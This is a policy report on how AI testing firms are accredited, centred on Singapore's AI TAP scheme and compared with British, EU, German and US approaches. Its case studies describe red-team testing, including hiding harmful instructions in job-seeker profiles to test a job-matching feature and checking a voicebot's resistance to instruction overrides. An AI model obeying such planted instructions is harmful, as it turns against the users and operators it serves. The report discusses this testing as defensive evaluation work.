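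The Singapore Accreditation Council belongs to the agreement, and its accreditation of CSA Group shows that it covers software-related laboratories. None of the 15 accreditations it listed between July and September 2026 has AI testing as its named field. Its full register may still include AI testing, since an information-technology laboratory might have such a test within its scope. A testing firm that wants recognition abroad could ask the council whether it would assess a well-defined AI test as information-technology testing.

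### The case for starting with a light scheme

Requiring all of ISO/IEC 17025 from the start might have left Singapore with no accredited testers. Technical testers are already scarce, and a small firm would have to write procedures, train staff to follow them and validate a set of tests that it might replace within months. A large consultancy could do this more easily than the specialist firms that did most of the work in the Sandbox.

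The methods are also new, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 isn't finished. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. Teo said in *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that "these are still very early days" for standards on the safety and reliability of agents. Detailed rules written in 2026 could commit firms to methods that soon look mistaken, while a scheme with broad criteria and a 12-month limit is easier to correct.

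A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose 20 firms apply, of which ten are competent. A light assessment passes nine of the competent firms and three of the others. A strict one passes seven of the competent firms and only one of the others:

| Way of choosing a tester | Firms available | Share that are competent |
|---|---|---|
| No accreditation | 20 | 50% |
| Light assessment | 12 | 75% |
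| Strict assessment | 8 | 88% |

The light scheme is much better than choosing at random, and it leaves buyers with 12 firms, compared with eight under the strict scheme. If the cost of the strict process discouraged four of the ten competent firms from applying, about four competent firms and one incompetent firm would pass, and the competent share would fall to about 81%. The strict scheme would then be only slightly more reliable than the light one, with less than half as many firms.

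### The case against it

That calculation depends on the assessor being able to tell competent firms from incompetent ones. If the assessor passed nine of the ten competent firms and nine of the ten incompetent ones, half of the accredited firms would be incompetent, the same share as before. Buyers would be worse off than with no scheme, because they would trust those firms more and check their work less.

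This could happen even with conscientious assessors. They can see whether a firm follows the Starter Kit, but nobody has published evidence that firms following it find more faults than firms that don't. The pilot couldn't provide any, because IMDA and the foundation did not seek the test results. It's also unknown whether the five accredited firms would reach the same findings if they tested the same chatbot. When government institutes made that kind of comparison, they found errors in their own software and large disagreements over grading.

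People also tend to overstate what an official label means when they describe it. Md Nur's headline describes Singapore as moving to "certify AI testers", and GovInsider describes accredited firms as able to verify the "integrity" of an organisation's AI networks. A hospital manager who reads these descriptions could reasonably conclude that the government has approved both the firm and its methods, even though the foundation warns that accreditation doesn't make a system safe.

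Defenders of the scheme can answer that buyers will hire testers anyway. Without accreditation, buyers would probably choose a well-known firm or the lowest price, and neither is obviously a better guide than the foundation's assessment. The Starter Kit also includes steps that are sensible even without a trial to prove their value, such as setting the threshold before the test and checking a language-model judge against human judgments. An assessor who rejects firms that skip these steps removes some bad testers.

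A light scheme was a reasonable way to begin, but it will be hard to defend if it doesn't change. The foundation could publish each firm's scope now at almost no cost. Before the first renewals in October 2027, it could also have all the accredited firms grade the same set of saved replies and see how closely their grades agree. Requirements on conflicts of interest and complaints don't depend on the state of AI research, so the fact that testing methods are new is no reason to leave them out.

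The foundation could take those requirements from ISO/IEC 17025 instead of writing its own. CREST, which accredits security testers, has similarly built on older rules. Firms that want its AI testing accreditation must already hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together, according to IT Brief Australia.

### The foundation as promoter and accreditor

The AI Verify Foundation also runs the Sandbox, maintains Moonshot, publishes a testing framework and recruits members, according to its website. When it launched the pilot, it said it wants the assurance market to grow. That goal gives it a reason to announce many accredited firms and to avoid the embarrassment of removing one.

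The AI Verify Foundation has close relations with the testers. Before it accredited Resaro and AIDX, its executive director, Lee Wan Sie, appeared with the heads of both firms on a panel about technical testing, according to the foundation. This is not improper, and people in such a small field can be expected to meet. But an assessor who has worked with a firm for a year may find it harder to fail that firm, or may read a vague answer generously because its people have been capable in the past.

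The foundation's membership creates a different pressure. TechNode Global reported that when the foundation opened in 2023, its premier members included Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce, and that they would help guide its strategic direction. Companies like these sell AI products that accredited firms may test, so they might prefer accreditation criteria that keep tests cheap and quick. There is no evidence that any member has tried to influence AI TAP, and the published material doesn't describe a role for members in accreditation decisions.

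Combining the roles also has benefits. The foundation learned from the Sandbox what testers find difficult, and an accreditor without that experience might have written criteria that looked rigorous but had little to do with the work. Accreditors that charge the laboratories they assess also have a financial reason to keep them as customers. The foundation has no income from AI TAP fees, so its incentive comes from its mission.

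The foundation promises an "independent accreditation process" but doesn't say in its published description who does the assessments or who makes the final decision. It could reduce its conflict of interest by giving the decision to a panel with no members responsible for promoting the market or running the Sandbox. Publishing the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals each year would let outsiders see whether the panel ever refuses applicants.

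The roles would be separated more completely if the Singapore Accreditation Council took over accreditation while the foundation continued to develop tests and bring firms and customers together. The council has experience of suspending laboratories, and its decisions are respected abroad. However, it would need assessors who understand AI testing, and many such people in Singapore work for the foundation or for the firms the council would assess.

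## Hiring a tester and judging its report

AI TAP gives a deployer a short list of firms, but the deployer still has to choose one, write a contract and decide what to do about the result. Customers and regulators usually get involved later, when someone shows them the report.

### Finding a firm that fits the risk

The deployer should first list its own risks, then ask each firm for its documented scope of accreditation. An insurer with a claims chatbot might worry most about wrong answers about coverage and leaks of other customers' claims. A firm accredited only for content-safety benchmarks would be a poor choice for this insurer, even if it runs them well.

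With only five accredited firms to choose from, the insurer may not find a good match. Guardrails AI is not among them, although AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists its work for Changi Airport and Changi General Hospital. The insurer could reasonably prefer an unaccredited specialist in insurance chatbots to an accredited firm that has never tested one. It would then have to check the specialist itself, by asking for an old report with the client's name removed, the names of the people who would do the work, and evidence that the firm's grader agrees with human experts. It would be useful to ask an accredited firm for the same things.

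The bidder should also explain why its proposed tests suit the product. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests and computing numbers is easy compared with knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them. A bidder who promises 5,000 prompts but never mentions flood cover probably hasn't thought much about the insurer's customers.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox is another way to find a tester. The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, and the deployer chooses a partner after commercial discussions. The two have three months to finish the testing and write a case study for publication. According to the foundation's overview for participants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the introductions are free but the tester may charge. IMDA and the foundation were working towards paying deployers part of that fee. Taking part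 doesn't bring regulatory approval.

### Agreeing access and disclosure before the first run

A tester with little access can count wrong answers but may not be able to explain them. In the 2025 pilot, the firm Verify AI tested a road-safety chatbot and struggled to trace why it invented answers without seeing how it retrieved documents (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The insurer should decide early whether the tester may see the standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the logs. If the insurer refuses, the tester should state this in the report, because readers might otherwise assume that the tester looked for causes and found none.

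The contract also has to protect customers' data. Testers can often use invented or anonymized records. If they need data that identifies customers, the contract should specify who may see it and when they must delete it.

Disclosure is harder to agree on. Under the Sandbox's rules, the results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester. IMDA, the foundation and other regulators receive them only if a participant asks to share them and the agency agrees. Regulators may observe a test unless a participant objects. A published Sandbox case therefore describes the testing, but a regulator who wants the scores has to ask the deployer.

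The parties should agree on these terms before any results exist, because neither will know which terms would make the chatbot look good. After a bad result, the insurer's lawyers will argue for secrecy. Besides recording the thresholds, the contract can require the insurer to pay the same fee whether the chatbot passes or fails. It can let the insurer correct factual errors in the draft but not rewrite the findings. It can also require any public summary to mention the failed tests, and let the tester correct a misleading summary.

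Another term should require the report to list any other outside tests of the same version that the insurer has commissioned. Otherwise, an insurer could hire three firms and show customers only the most favorable report. Every statement in that report might be true, but a customer who knew about the other two would read it differently.

### What accreditation leaves with the buyer

AI TAP accreditation doesn't certify a system, cover later changes or relieve the buyer of the remaining risk. The AI Verify Foundation also warns that the assessment doesn't cover emergent risks, differences in deployment or integration with third-party systems, and it leaves any further safeguards to the buyer.

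Emergent risks appear only when people use the system or when its parts interact in ways nobody planned. For example, customers might discover that the insurer's chatbot promises faster payment to anyone who mentions a sick child, and tell each other online. Deployment differences arise when the live system differs from the one the firm tested. The test copy might hold 50 policy documents, while the live chatbot holds 5,000, many of them out of date.

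The exclusion of integration risks matters most, because each connection to another system adds a possible point of failure. If the insurer's chatbot sends repair requests to a garage's booking system, a misread field could send a customer's medical details to a mechanic. A buyer who relies on the accredited firm to catch this may find that nobody tested for it. The insurer should list every outside system the chatbot connects to and name someone to test each connection, whether the accredited firm, the insurer's own engineers or the garage's software supplier.

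### A published case: job matching at JobStreet

AIDX Tech's test of a feature on the job site JobStreet shows how much a reader can learn from a published Sandbox case. The feature compares a jobseeker's profile with an advertisement, explains how well they match and suggests how the applicant could stand out. JobStreet's parent group, SEEK, wanted an outside check to add to its own. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes the tests:

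| Risk | What AIDX did | Size and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Checked each claim about a jobseeker against the profile; compared the output for reworded versions of the same profile | 100 invented jobseekers and 900 reworded profiles; a language model judged how similar the outputs were |
| Undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts | Hid harmful instructions in the profile summary, and used ten attack methods | One profile for each prompt; a language model scored from 1 to 5 how far the feature obeyed |
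| Bias | Changed one attribute, such as race, gender or the prestige of a past employer, and kept the rest | About 5,000 profiles based on 10 to 15 jobseekers in each of three industries; a language model compared the outputs |

AIDX spent 40 working days on the project and SEEK spent four. People at AIDX checked the invented profiles and reviewed a sample of the automatic grading.

A reader can conclude that AIDX tested the application, not just its model, and chose sensible methods for the risks. The case study also reports a weakness in the feature, which often carried on mechanically with job matching instead of steering away when a profile contained harmful material.

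A reader can't conclude that the feature is accurate or fair, because Sandbox participants don't publish their results. The foundation describes how AIDX calculated the scores but gives no pass marks, and it doesn't name the language model in the feature or the one that graded it. A reader who had the accuracy score would still need to know how AIDX averaged it, because the description of the test mentions both a total across all claims and an average across jobseekers. If one jobseeker's explanation contains 18 claims, all correct, and another's contains two, one of them correct, the first method gives 95% and the second gives 75%.

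AIDX also did not test for bias by age, nationality, marital status or disability. The case study is inconsistent on religion, listing it with race as a tested attribute in one place and as untested elsewhere. The 5,000 bias profiles are based on only 30 to 45 invented people in office administration, technology and hospitality, so they show little about how the feature treats people in other occupations, such as nurses or welders. The tests did not cover the separate system that decides which jobseekers see the feature, so they would not show whether that system wrongly excluded older applicants.

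SEEK also ran the tests. AIDX supplied the profiles, and SEEK paired them with advertisements, ran them through a copy of its live system and sent back the output files. This kept outsiders away from SEEK's computers, but AIDX had to trust that the copy matched the live feature and that the files were complete. There is no sign that SEEK altered anything. AIDX could have relied less on SEEK by watching the run or repeating a random sample of it.

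AIDX did this work months before the foundation accredited it, so the accreditation says nothing about how well AIDX carried out this particular test.

Softserve was more open about the limits of its earlier test of report summaries at Changi General Hospital. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) reports that the team used about 100 anonymised reports and acknowledged that these were too few to capture the variety in such documents. The team suggested that estimating real-world accuracy might take 1,000. It also found that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting a fact wrongly. The scores are confidential, but a doctor who reads this knows to be cautious about any score from that test.

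### Reading the numbers and deciding

The first thing to check in a full report is whether the version on the cover is the version now on sale. The next is how the tester arrived at any overall score. Imagine that the insurer's report contains these results:

| Test | Prompts | Acceptable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 800 | 796 | 99.5% |
| Questions about cover | 150 | 135 | 90% |
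| Requests for another customer's claim | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| All tests | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

An advertisement could truthfully say that the chatbot gave acceptable answers 97.5% of the time. But four-fifths of the prompts concerned offensive content, so that figure mostly reflects how the chatbot handled those. It mishandled six of the 50 requests for someone else's claim, and a single real leak could cause a customer serious trouble and bring in the privacy regulator. Average scores can also hide serious failures. If a chatbot scores 1, the safest mark, on 99 attacks and 5 on another, its average is 1.04.

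A customer who sees only a summary can still ask which version the firm tested, what it left out, which tests the chatbot failed at first, and whether the firm also sells the insurer other services. A regulator can also ask for the record of the run, then have someone regrade a sample of the answers.

The insurer could also launch the chatbot for general questions only, with no access to customers' claims, which would prevent the leak while the developers fix it. One answer in ten about cover would still be wrong. The insurer might accept that if staff confirm the cover before anyone relies on it, and it should record who accepted the risk and why. If no manager is willing to sign off on the risk, the insurer probably shouldn't launch.

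### When to test again

Before launch, the insurer should list the events that call for a new test, while nobody is under pressure to skip one. Good triggers would include a new model, a change to the standing instructions, a new tool, a new group of users, or a set number of complaints about the same fault. A fixed date for retesting is also useful, because a supplier may change the model without telling anyone.

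Repairs count as changes too. Knovel Engineering tested a voicebot that plays patients for medical students at Nanyang Technological University. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that after the fixes the voicebot was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but the updates made its handling of English and Chinese less stable. Knovel found this by rerunning its tests and comparing the results with the earlier ones.

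Repeat tests should cost less than the first. AIDX spent 30 of its 40 days at JobStreet understanding the application, choosing industries and preparing the profiles and datasets, and the other ten analysing the results and drafting the report. If the application's inputs stay the same, a second test with the same material might take roughly a quarter of the time, plus the time needed to prepare some new profiles. A deployer should agree the price of a retest in the original contract, while it can still choose another firm.

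### The deployer chooses and pays

The company with the most to lose from a bad report usually picks and pays the tester. The tester can favor that company without lying. Suppose it grades 200 answers from a chatbot that needs 95% to pass, and finds eight clear failures and six doubtful answers. The chatbot passes with 96% if the tester counts the doubtful answers as acceptable, and fails with 93% if it counts them as failures. A tester that hopes to be hired again next year may sincerely come to see all six as harmless.

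The hope of future work can affect even free tests. The foundation tells deployers in its Sandbox overview that testers may seek commercial outcomes, especially after a free test. Selling advice and repairs can also affect tests. The foundation describes Knovel as a consultancy and solution provider, and Softserve develops software, though neither case study suggests that the firm repaired the application it tested.

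### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there that tested what happens when regulators change this arrangement.

Under the usual arrangement, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. In the experiment, some plants were assigned auditors at random and could no longer shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid these auditors, so they didn't risk their fees by reporting bad news. Other people then remeasured some of the emissions, which could expose an auditor who had invented a reading.

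Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller fraction of plants. The plants in turn reduced their pollution, likely because it had become harder to pass an audit without doing so.

In the experiment, auditors reported more truthfully once the reform changed their incentives, so a lack of skill can't have been the main reason for the false reports. An accreditor that examined only their ability to measure smoke could have approved them all. AI TAP's published criteria don't require impartiality, so they offer little protection against this problem.

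The Gujarat results also suggest a check that a regulator could make on AI testers. If many reports use a 95% threshold, and 20 scores fall between 95% and 96% but only two between 94% and 95%, the difference is unlikely to be chance. It could still be innocent, since developers often repair a product until it just passes. The regulator should therefore compare scores from the first run, before any repairs.

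### Where the comparison is weak

A second technician can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was far too low, but two AI testers may disagree for honest reasons, because the chatbot's answers vary and graders judge them differently. Only a large gap between their results, or a pattern over many reports, would show that a tester had been too lenient.

Factory owners and AI deployers also have different incentives to get an honest report. A factory's neighbours breathe most of its smoke, so its owner gains from a false report and bears little of the harm. A hospital with a dangerous chatbot faces injured patients and lawsuits, so it may badly want to know about the faults. This is a good reason to expect more honesty in AI testing, but it is weaker for harms that victims are unlikely to notice. A jobseeker who gets worse advice because of her race will probably never find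 out, and the job site may face no consequences.

The Gujarat audits were also part of pollution regulation, while a company in Singapore doesn't have to join the Sandbox or hire an accredited tester. If the foundation imposed a tester on it, the company might stop testing. Because the experiment changed several things at once, its main results can't show whether random assignment would work without central payment and re-checks.

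### Changing who pays, chooses and checks

Under pooled funding, deployers would pay into a central fund and the fund would pay testers, so no tester would depend on one client's goodwill. Someone would have to run the fund and set the fees, and the owner of a simple chatbot might end up subsidising the test of a complicated one. A fixed fee also gives the tester a reason to do as little work as possible. Singapore's planned subsidy for Sandbox tests would still leave the tester dependent on its client, because the money would go to the deployer, who would then pay the tester.

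A third body could assign the testers instead, but this would match testers to products less well. With five accredited firms, perhaps only one can test medical advice in Malay, and then the body would have no other firm to assign. Rotation also wastes effort. AIDX spent ten of its 40 days getting to know JobStreet's application and its inputs, and a new firm would have to repeat much of that work. The body could limit both problems by choosing at random among firms with the right scope and keeping the chosen firm for two or three years.

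Re-testing a sample of reports leaves the deployer free to choose its tester. How well this works depends on the size of the sample. If accredited firms issue 20 reports in a year and four of them are too lenient, checking two at random gives a 37% chance of including at least one of the four. Checking five raises it to 72%. A full re-test could take weeks and needs a frozen copy of the application, which many deployers won't have kept. Regrading the saved answers takes much less work and would catch generous grading, but it can't reveal that the tester asked only easy questions.

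A duty to publish would let customers and rival testers find weak work. It could also discourage the companies that most need testing, since testing is voluntary and a bad result would be public. Detailed reports may also help attackers. A milder rule would make deployers publish the scope, thresholds and first scores, while the prompts and unrepaired weaknesses stay private. This would still require much more disclosure than the Sandbox does.

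Limits on consulting would stop a firm from testing a product it helped to build or repair. Small firms would lose income, and clients would lose advice from the people who understand the faults best. The rule could let testers explain a fault and its likely cause in the report, but bar them from selling the repair to the same client for a year before or after the test. A large consultancy would need to apply the limit across all its departments, because otherwise one department could test a client's product while another sold that client advice.

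The foundation could start with regrading and the consulting limit, because neither requires a new fund or takes away the deployer's choice. It could make both conditions of renewal in October 2027. Regrading would require the foundation to collect saved answers from accredited firms and give up its Sandbox practice of leaving the results with the deployer and the tester.

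## How other countries decide whom to trust as a tester

Singapore's AI TAP vouches for testing firms. Elsewhere, governments and private bodies mostly vouch for individual testers, for the way a company manages its AI, or for the product. An insurer with a claims chatbot would learn something different in each case:

| Who or what gets the approval | Where | What the insurer would learn |
|---|---|---|
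| The testing firm | Singapore | The firm can do certain kinds of test |
| The individual tester | Planned in the United Kingdom | The person has certain skills and has accepted a code of ethics |
| One testing process | Considered in the United Kingdom | The firm's method for, say, bias audits meets a standard |
| A company's management of AI | Many countries, including the United Kingdom and Singapore | The company has procedures for controlling the risks of its AI |
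| The product | Germany from 2027, the EU for some high-risk systems, and private schemes | The product met stated requirements when somebody checked it |

### The United Kingdom's three options

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the British plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). The roadmap counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, although third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. "Assurance" here includes reviews of risk management and governance as well as technical tests.

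*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes three ways the department considered to improve quality, and the drawbacks of each. The first was to certify or register individuals. Firms could then show clients what their staff know, and people entering the field would have a career path. But somebody has to design and teach the qualifications, and AI may change faster than a syllabus can. The government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

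The second option was to certify processes. A firm could get one certificate for testing how well models perform and another for auditing them for bias. This would quickly make methods more consistent, and certificates based on international standards might help British firms win work abroad. The drawback was the time and expense, which the government said had kept many firms out of a similar scheme in cybersecurity.

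The third option was to accredit firms. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditor, would assess whether a firm was competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS would need technical standards to do this, but few existed, and those were narrow.

AI TAP falls between the second and third options, because the AI Verify Foundation accredits firms but examines each of their testing services separately.

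### Why Britain didn't accredit firms first

The department chose to start with individuals. *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, an article by Bourne and Leader for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes process certification and firm accreditation as longer-term goals. The roadmap's reason for starting there was that the market was too young to set "generalisable requirements" for certifying organisations, as quoted by Wiggin (2025), another law firm.

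Such requirements are hard to write because assurance firms do very different work. One firm may test a hiring tool for bias, while another reads a hospital's AI policies and interviews its managers. A rule that applied to both would have to be vague, such as one requiring staff to have "appropriate expertise".

Singapore avoided much of this problem by limiting AI TAP to technical tests of generative AI applications and accrediting firms for particular services. An assessor does not need a general theory of AI assurance to check whether a firm that tests chatbots sets its thresholds before testing. The British objection is therefore weaker against a narrow scheme than against one for the whole market.

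Vouching for individuals also has advantages over accrediting firms. A firm keeps its accreditation even if its two best testers leave, while a personal certificate moves with the tester. A register can also make people personally accountable, provided somebody investigates complaints and can remove members. But a skilled tester can't do much in a firm that keeps poor records or lets its sales staff rewrite reports.

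Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, said accountants could apply an existing standard, ISAE 3000, to AI assurance, though she acknowledged a debate about whether it is enough. ISAE 3000 applies to assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. It covers how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not testing details such as how many prompts to send a chatbot.

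### What the British consortium has done

In June 2026 the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS, the British standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, made seven policy recommendations on professionalising AI assurance.

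BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who accept it
- requirements for the information that assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work across borders
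- recommendations for expanding the profession and eventually recognising it formally

The consortium will also consider whether certification or registration makes more sense, and how far either should cover people who test their own employer's AI.

By September work was under way, but the UK still had no agreed competency framework, according to *One year on* (2026), a notice from techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group. The government had promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026, but in September techUK still described the fund as about to take applications. The National Physical Laboratory had meanwhile opened a Centre for AI Measurement to work on comparable measurements, which both professional standards and firm accreditation would need.

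A UK insurer that wants to hire a tester today therefore has no national register to consult and no UKAS accreditation designed for AI application testers to look for. The plan may change, since the Starmer government that published it ended in 2026.

### Certificates for managing AI

UKAS does accredit firms for a different kind of AI work, certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It accredited BSI in November 2025 and described this as its first such accreditation. Singapore had introduced accreditation for these certifiers in February 2025.

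An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. UKAS assesses BSI's competence, impartiality and consistency under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI then audits the company, which is responsible for checking its own AI. An auditor may ask for proof that the company tested its chatbot, but neither BSI nor UKAS has to test the chatbot itself.

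A certified hospital might have a manager responsible for AI risks, a list of approved models and a monthly review of complaints. Its chatbot could still give a doctor the adult dose for a child. The certificate is useful because it gives some reason to think the hospital would notice a complaint about the error and act on it, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot gets doses wrong.

People sometimes overstate what these certificates mean. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* credits Corsight, a facial recognition company, with "ISO 42001 accreditation". Corsight has a certificate for how it manages AI, whereas accreditation would mean it was competent to certify others. BSI had separately tested the company's product, including for bias and performance on poor-quality data, so a police force choosing a facial recognition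 system should ask for those results first.

UKAS's assessors watch certifiers at work, a practice that would be useful in accrediting testers. In September 2025 they were doing this in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were then close to finishing UKAS's process, and another 12 had applications in progress.

Certifiers also have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. When BSI announced the standard, BSI's Mark Thirwell warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI helped write the standard and sells the audits it governs, so it gains from stricter entry requirements, but the warning may still be right.

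### Testing the product

In October 2026 BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometric systems, language models and managing product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language-model scheme most closely resembles the work of Singapore's accredited firms. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers technical tests of a model that the client has adapted, in realistic uses and against "defined, measurable criteria".

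An insurer would need to see those criteria, because BSI's description doesn't list them or explain who chooses the pass mark. BSI promotes the service by citing its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. These show that accreditors in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States trust it to audit management systems. They do not cover testing language models, and BSI mentions no accreditation that does.

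In its more general service, AI Performance, BSI checks whether a system meets the manufacturer's own claims about performance, bias and robustness, using metrics from international standards (BSI). A successful client gets a confirmation letter (BSI, *AI Performance*, 2025). The test is only as demanding as the claim. If an insurer claims that its chatbot answers 80% of questions about cover correctly, and BSI finds that it answers 82% correctly, the claim is true even though the chatbot gets nearly one question in five wrong.

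Germany's TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, will start a joint certification programme in 2027. They have finished a pilot with a software company, a state police force and CoPilot Pflege. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certificates, which companies can choose independently:

| Certificate | What TÜV does |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Checks basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk |
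| AI Risk Coverage | Uses documents and site visits to check how the provider limits the risks of a particular use |
| AI Assurance | Also tests selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs |

Hesse mentions technical tests only for AI Assurance, but a customer might reasonably assume from the name that "AI Risk Coverage" involves attacking the product. Even for AI Assurance, TÜV tests selected properties, so the customer has to ask which ones.

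In a representative German poll of 1,009 people, 55% said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check AI safety, and 6% said the manufacturers. TÜV, which sells such tests, published the poll. The results show that people prefer outside testers, but the respondents had no way of knowing which ones are competent.

### How the EU approves its testers

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, member states approve outside organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale.

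The organisation applies to an authority in its own country, normally with an accreditation certificate from the national accreditor. The authority checks its competence, independence, security and insurance, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within a short period, the organisation can start work as a notified body. The authority must keep monitoring it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. A notified body can't help design the systems it assesses or sell advice that would compromise its judgement.

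Accreditation comes before notification and doesn't replace it. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric systems under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditor for systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories. Neither announcement describes the company as a notified body.

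These approvals matter less for chatbots than they may appear to. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their makers can often avoid one by following recognised European standards. Hiring is also listed as high-risk, but companies that make hiring tools assess their own products. A hospital chatbot that counts as a medical device may need a notified body under medical device law, but most customer-service chatbots don't need one.

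An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has also delayed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into other products from 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones.

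Part of the reason was delay in preparing the technical standards and setting up the national assessment frameworks that testers need, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission also plans guidelines on the competence and designation of assessment bodies, according to a document published by IPEX, an information exchange for European parliaments. Europe wrote detailed legal duties for its assessors before it had finished the standards they would use, while Singapore launched AI TAP with a usable testing guide but few published duties for the firms.

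### The United States

The American government has no equivalent of AI TAP. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, tests models itself under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's recent drafts explain how to run and report evaluations but don't set up a way to recognise competent evaluators. NIST's long-running programme for accrediting laboratories, including those that test cryptographic software, could serve as a precedent.

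In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813, which would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. The original version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

The legal defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state could have revoked a certifier's approval, but it would first have needed the expertise to recognise bad work. Officials would have faced much the same task as AI TAP's assessors, with more money at stake.

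Another California law, Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators. Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits from an earlier version. The law doesn't set qualifications for evaluators, so a developer can name a firm in its report without showing that the firm was competent.

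Private schemes have filled some of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists AIUC certification among BSI's services and describes it as an audit and test of an agent's safety, security, reliability and operational controls. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to want a strict test. That incentive weakens if the policy excludes the most serious harms or has a low limit, so a buyer should read the policy as well as the certificate.

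### Security testers that use AI

CREST, an international industry body for cybersecurity, added an AI module to its accreditation for penetration testers in July 2026. Penetration testers break into clients' computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that ten firms were the first to pass.

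The module covers firms that use AI in their own work, whether or not their clients have AI products. For example, if a firm used a language model to search a bank's network for unpatched servers, CREST would examine whether the firm governed that model responsibly. If the insurer hired one of these firms to test its chatbot, the accreditation would be no evidence that the firm could tell a safe answer from a harmful one or measure how often the chatbot misstated a policy.

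The module is needed because 69% of security providers in a CREST survey already used AI in daily work, and clients have good reason to ask where an AI tool sends the details of their networks. But "AI accreditation" on a firm's website could refer to either kind of scheme, and the two have very little in common.

### Who tests frontier models

Developers test their own frontier models before release and give some outside testers access, including government institutes such as UK AISI and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The developer usually decides which private evaluators get access, and no accreditor has assessed whether they are competent at this work.

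Accreditation to test applications would not fill the gap, because application testers and frontier evaluators need to find out different things. The insurer's chatbot passes its content-safety test if it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A frontier evaluator needs to know whether the model could give a useful explanation if somebody got past the safeguards or stole the model. That may require a version of the model without safeguards, biologists who can judge the answer, and secure storage.

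Incompetent evaluators can also underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer will tighten security if its model can solve at least 10 of 20 hacking tasks. A skilled evaluator gives the model suitable tools and several attempts at each task, and it solves 12. A less skilled evaluator uses a basic set-up, and the same model solves five. The second report is more reassuring, so a developer in a hurry to launch may prefer it.

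The EU asks for outside evaluation of frontier models in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. A developer that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

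The exception is reasonable when there are so few evaluators, but it makes the meaning of "qualified" important. A developer could set the standard high enough to reject every applicant, or low enough to hire a friendly novice. A public list of evaluators and the risks each is competent to test would make both harder.

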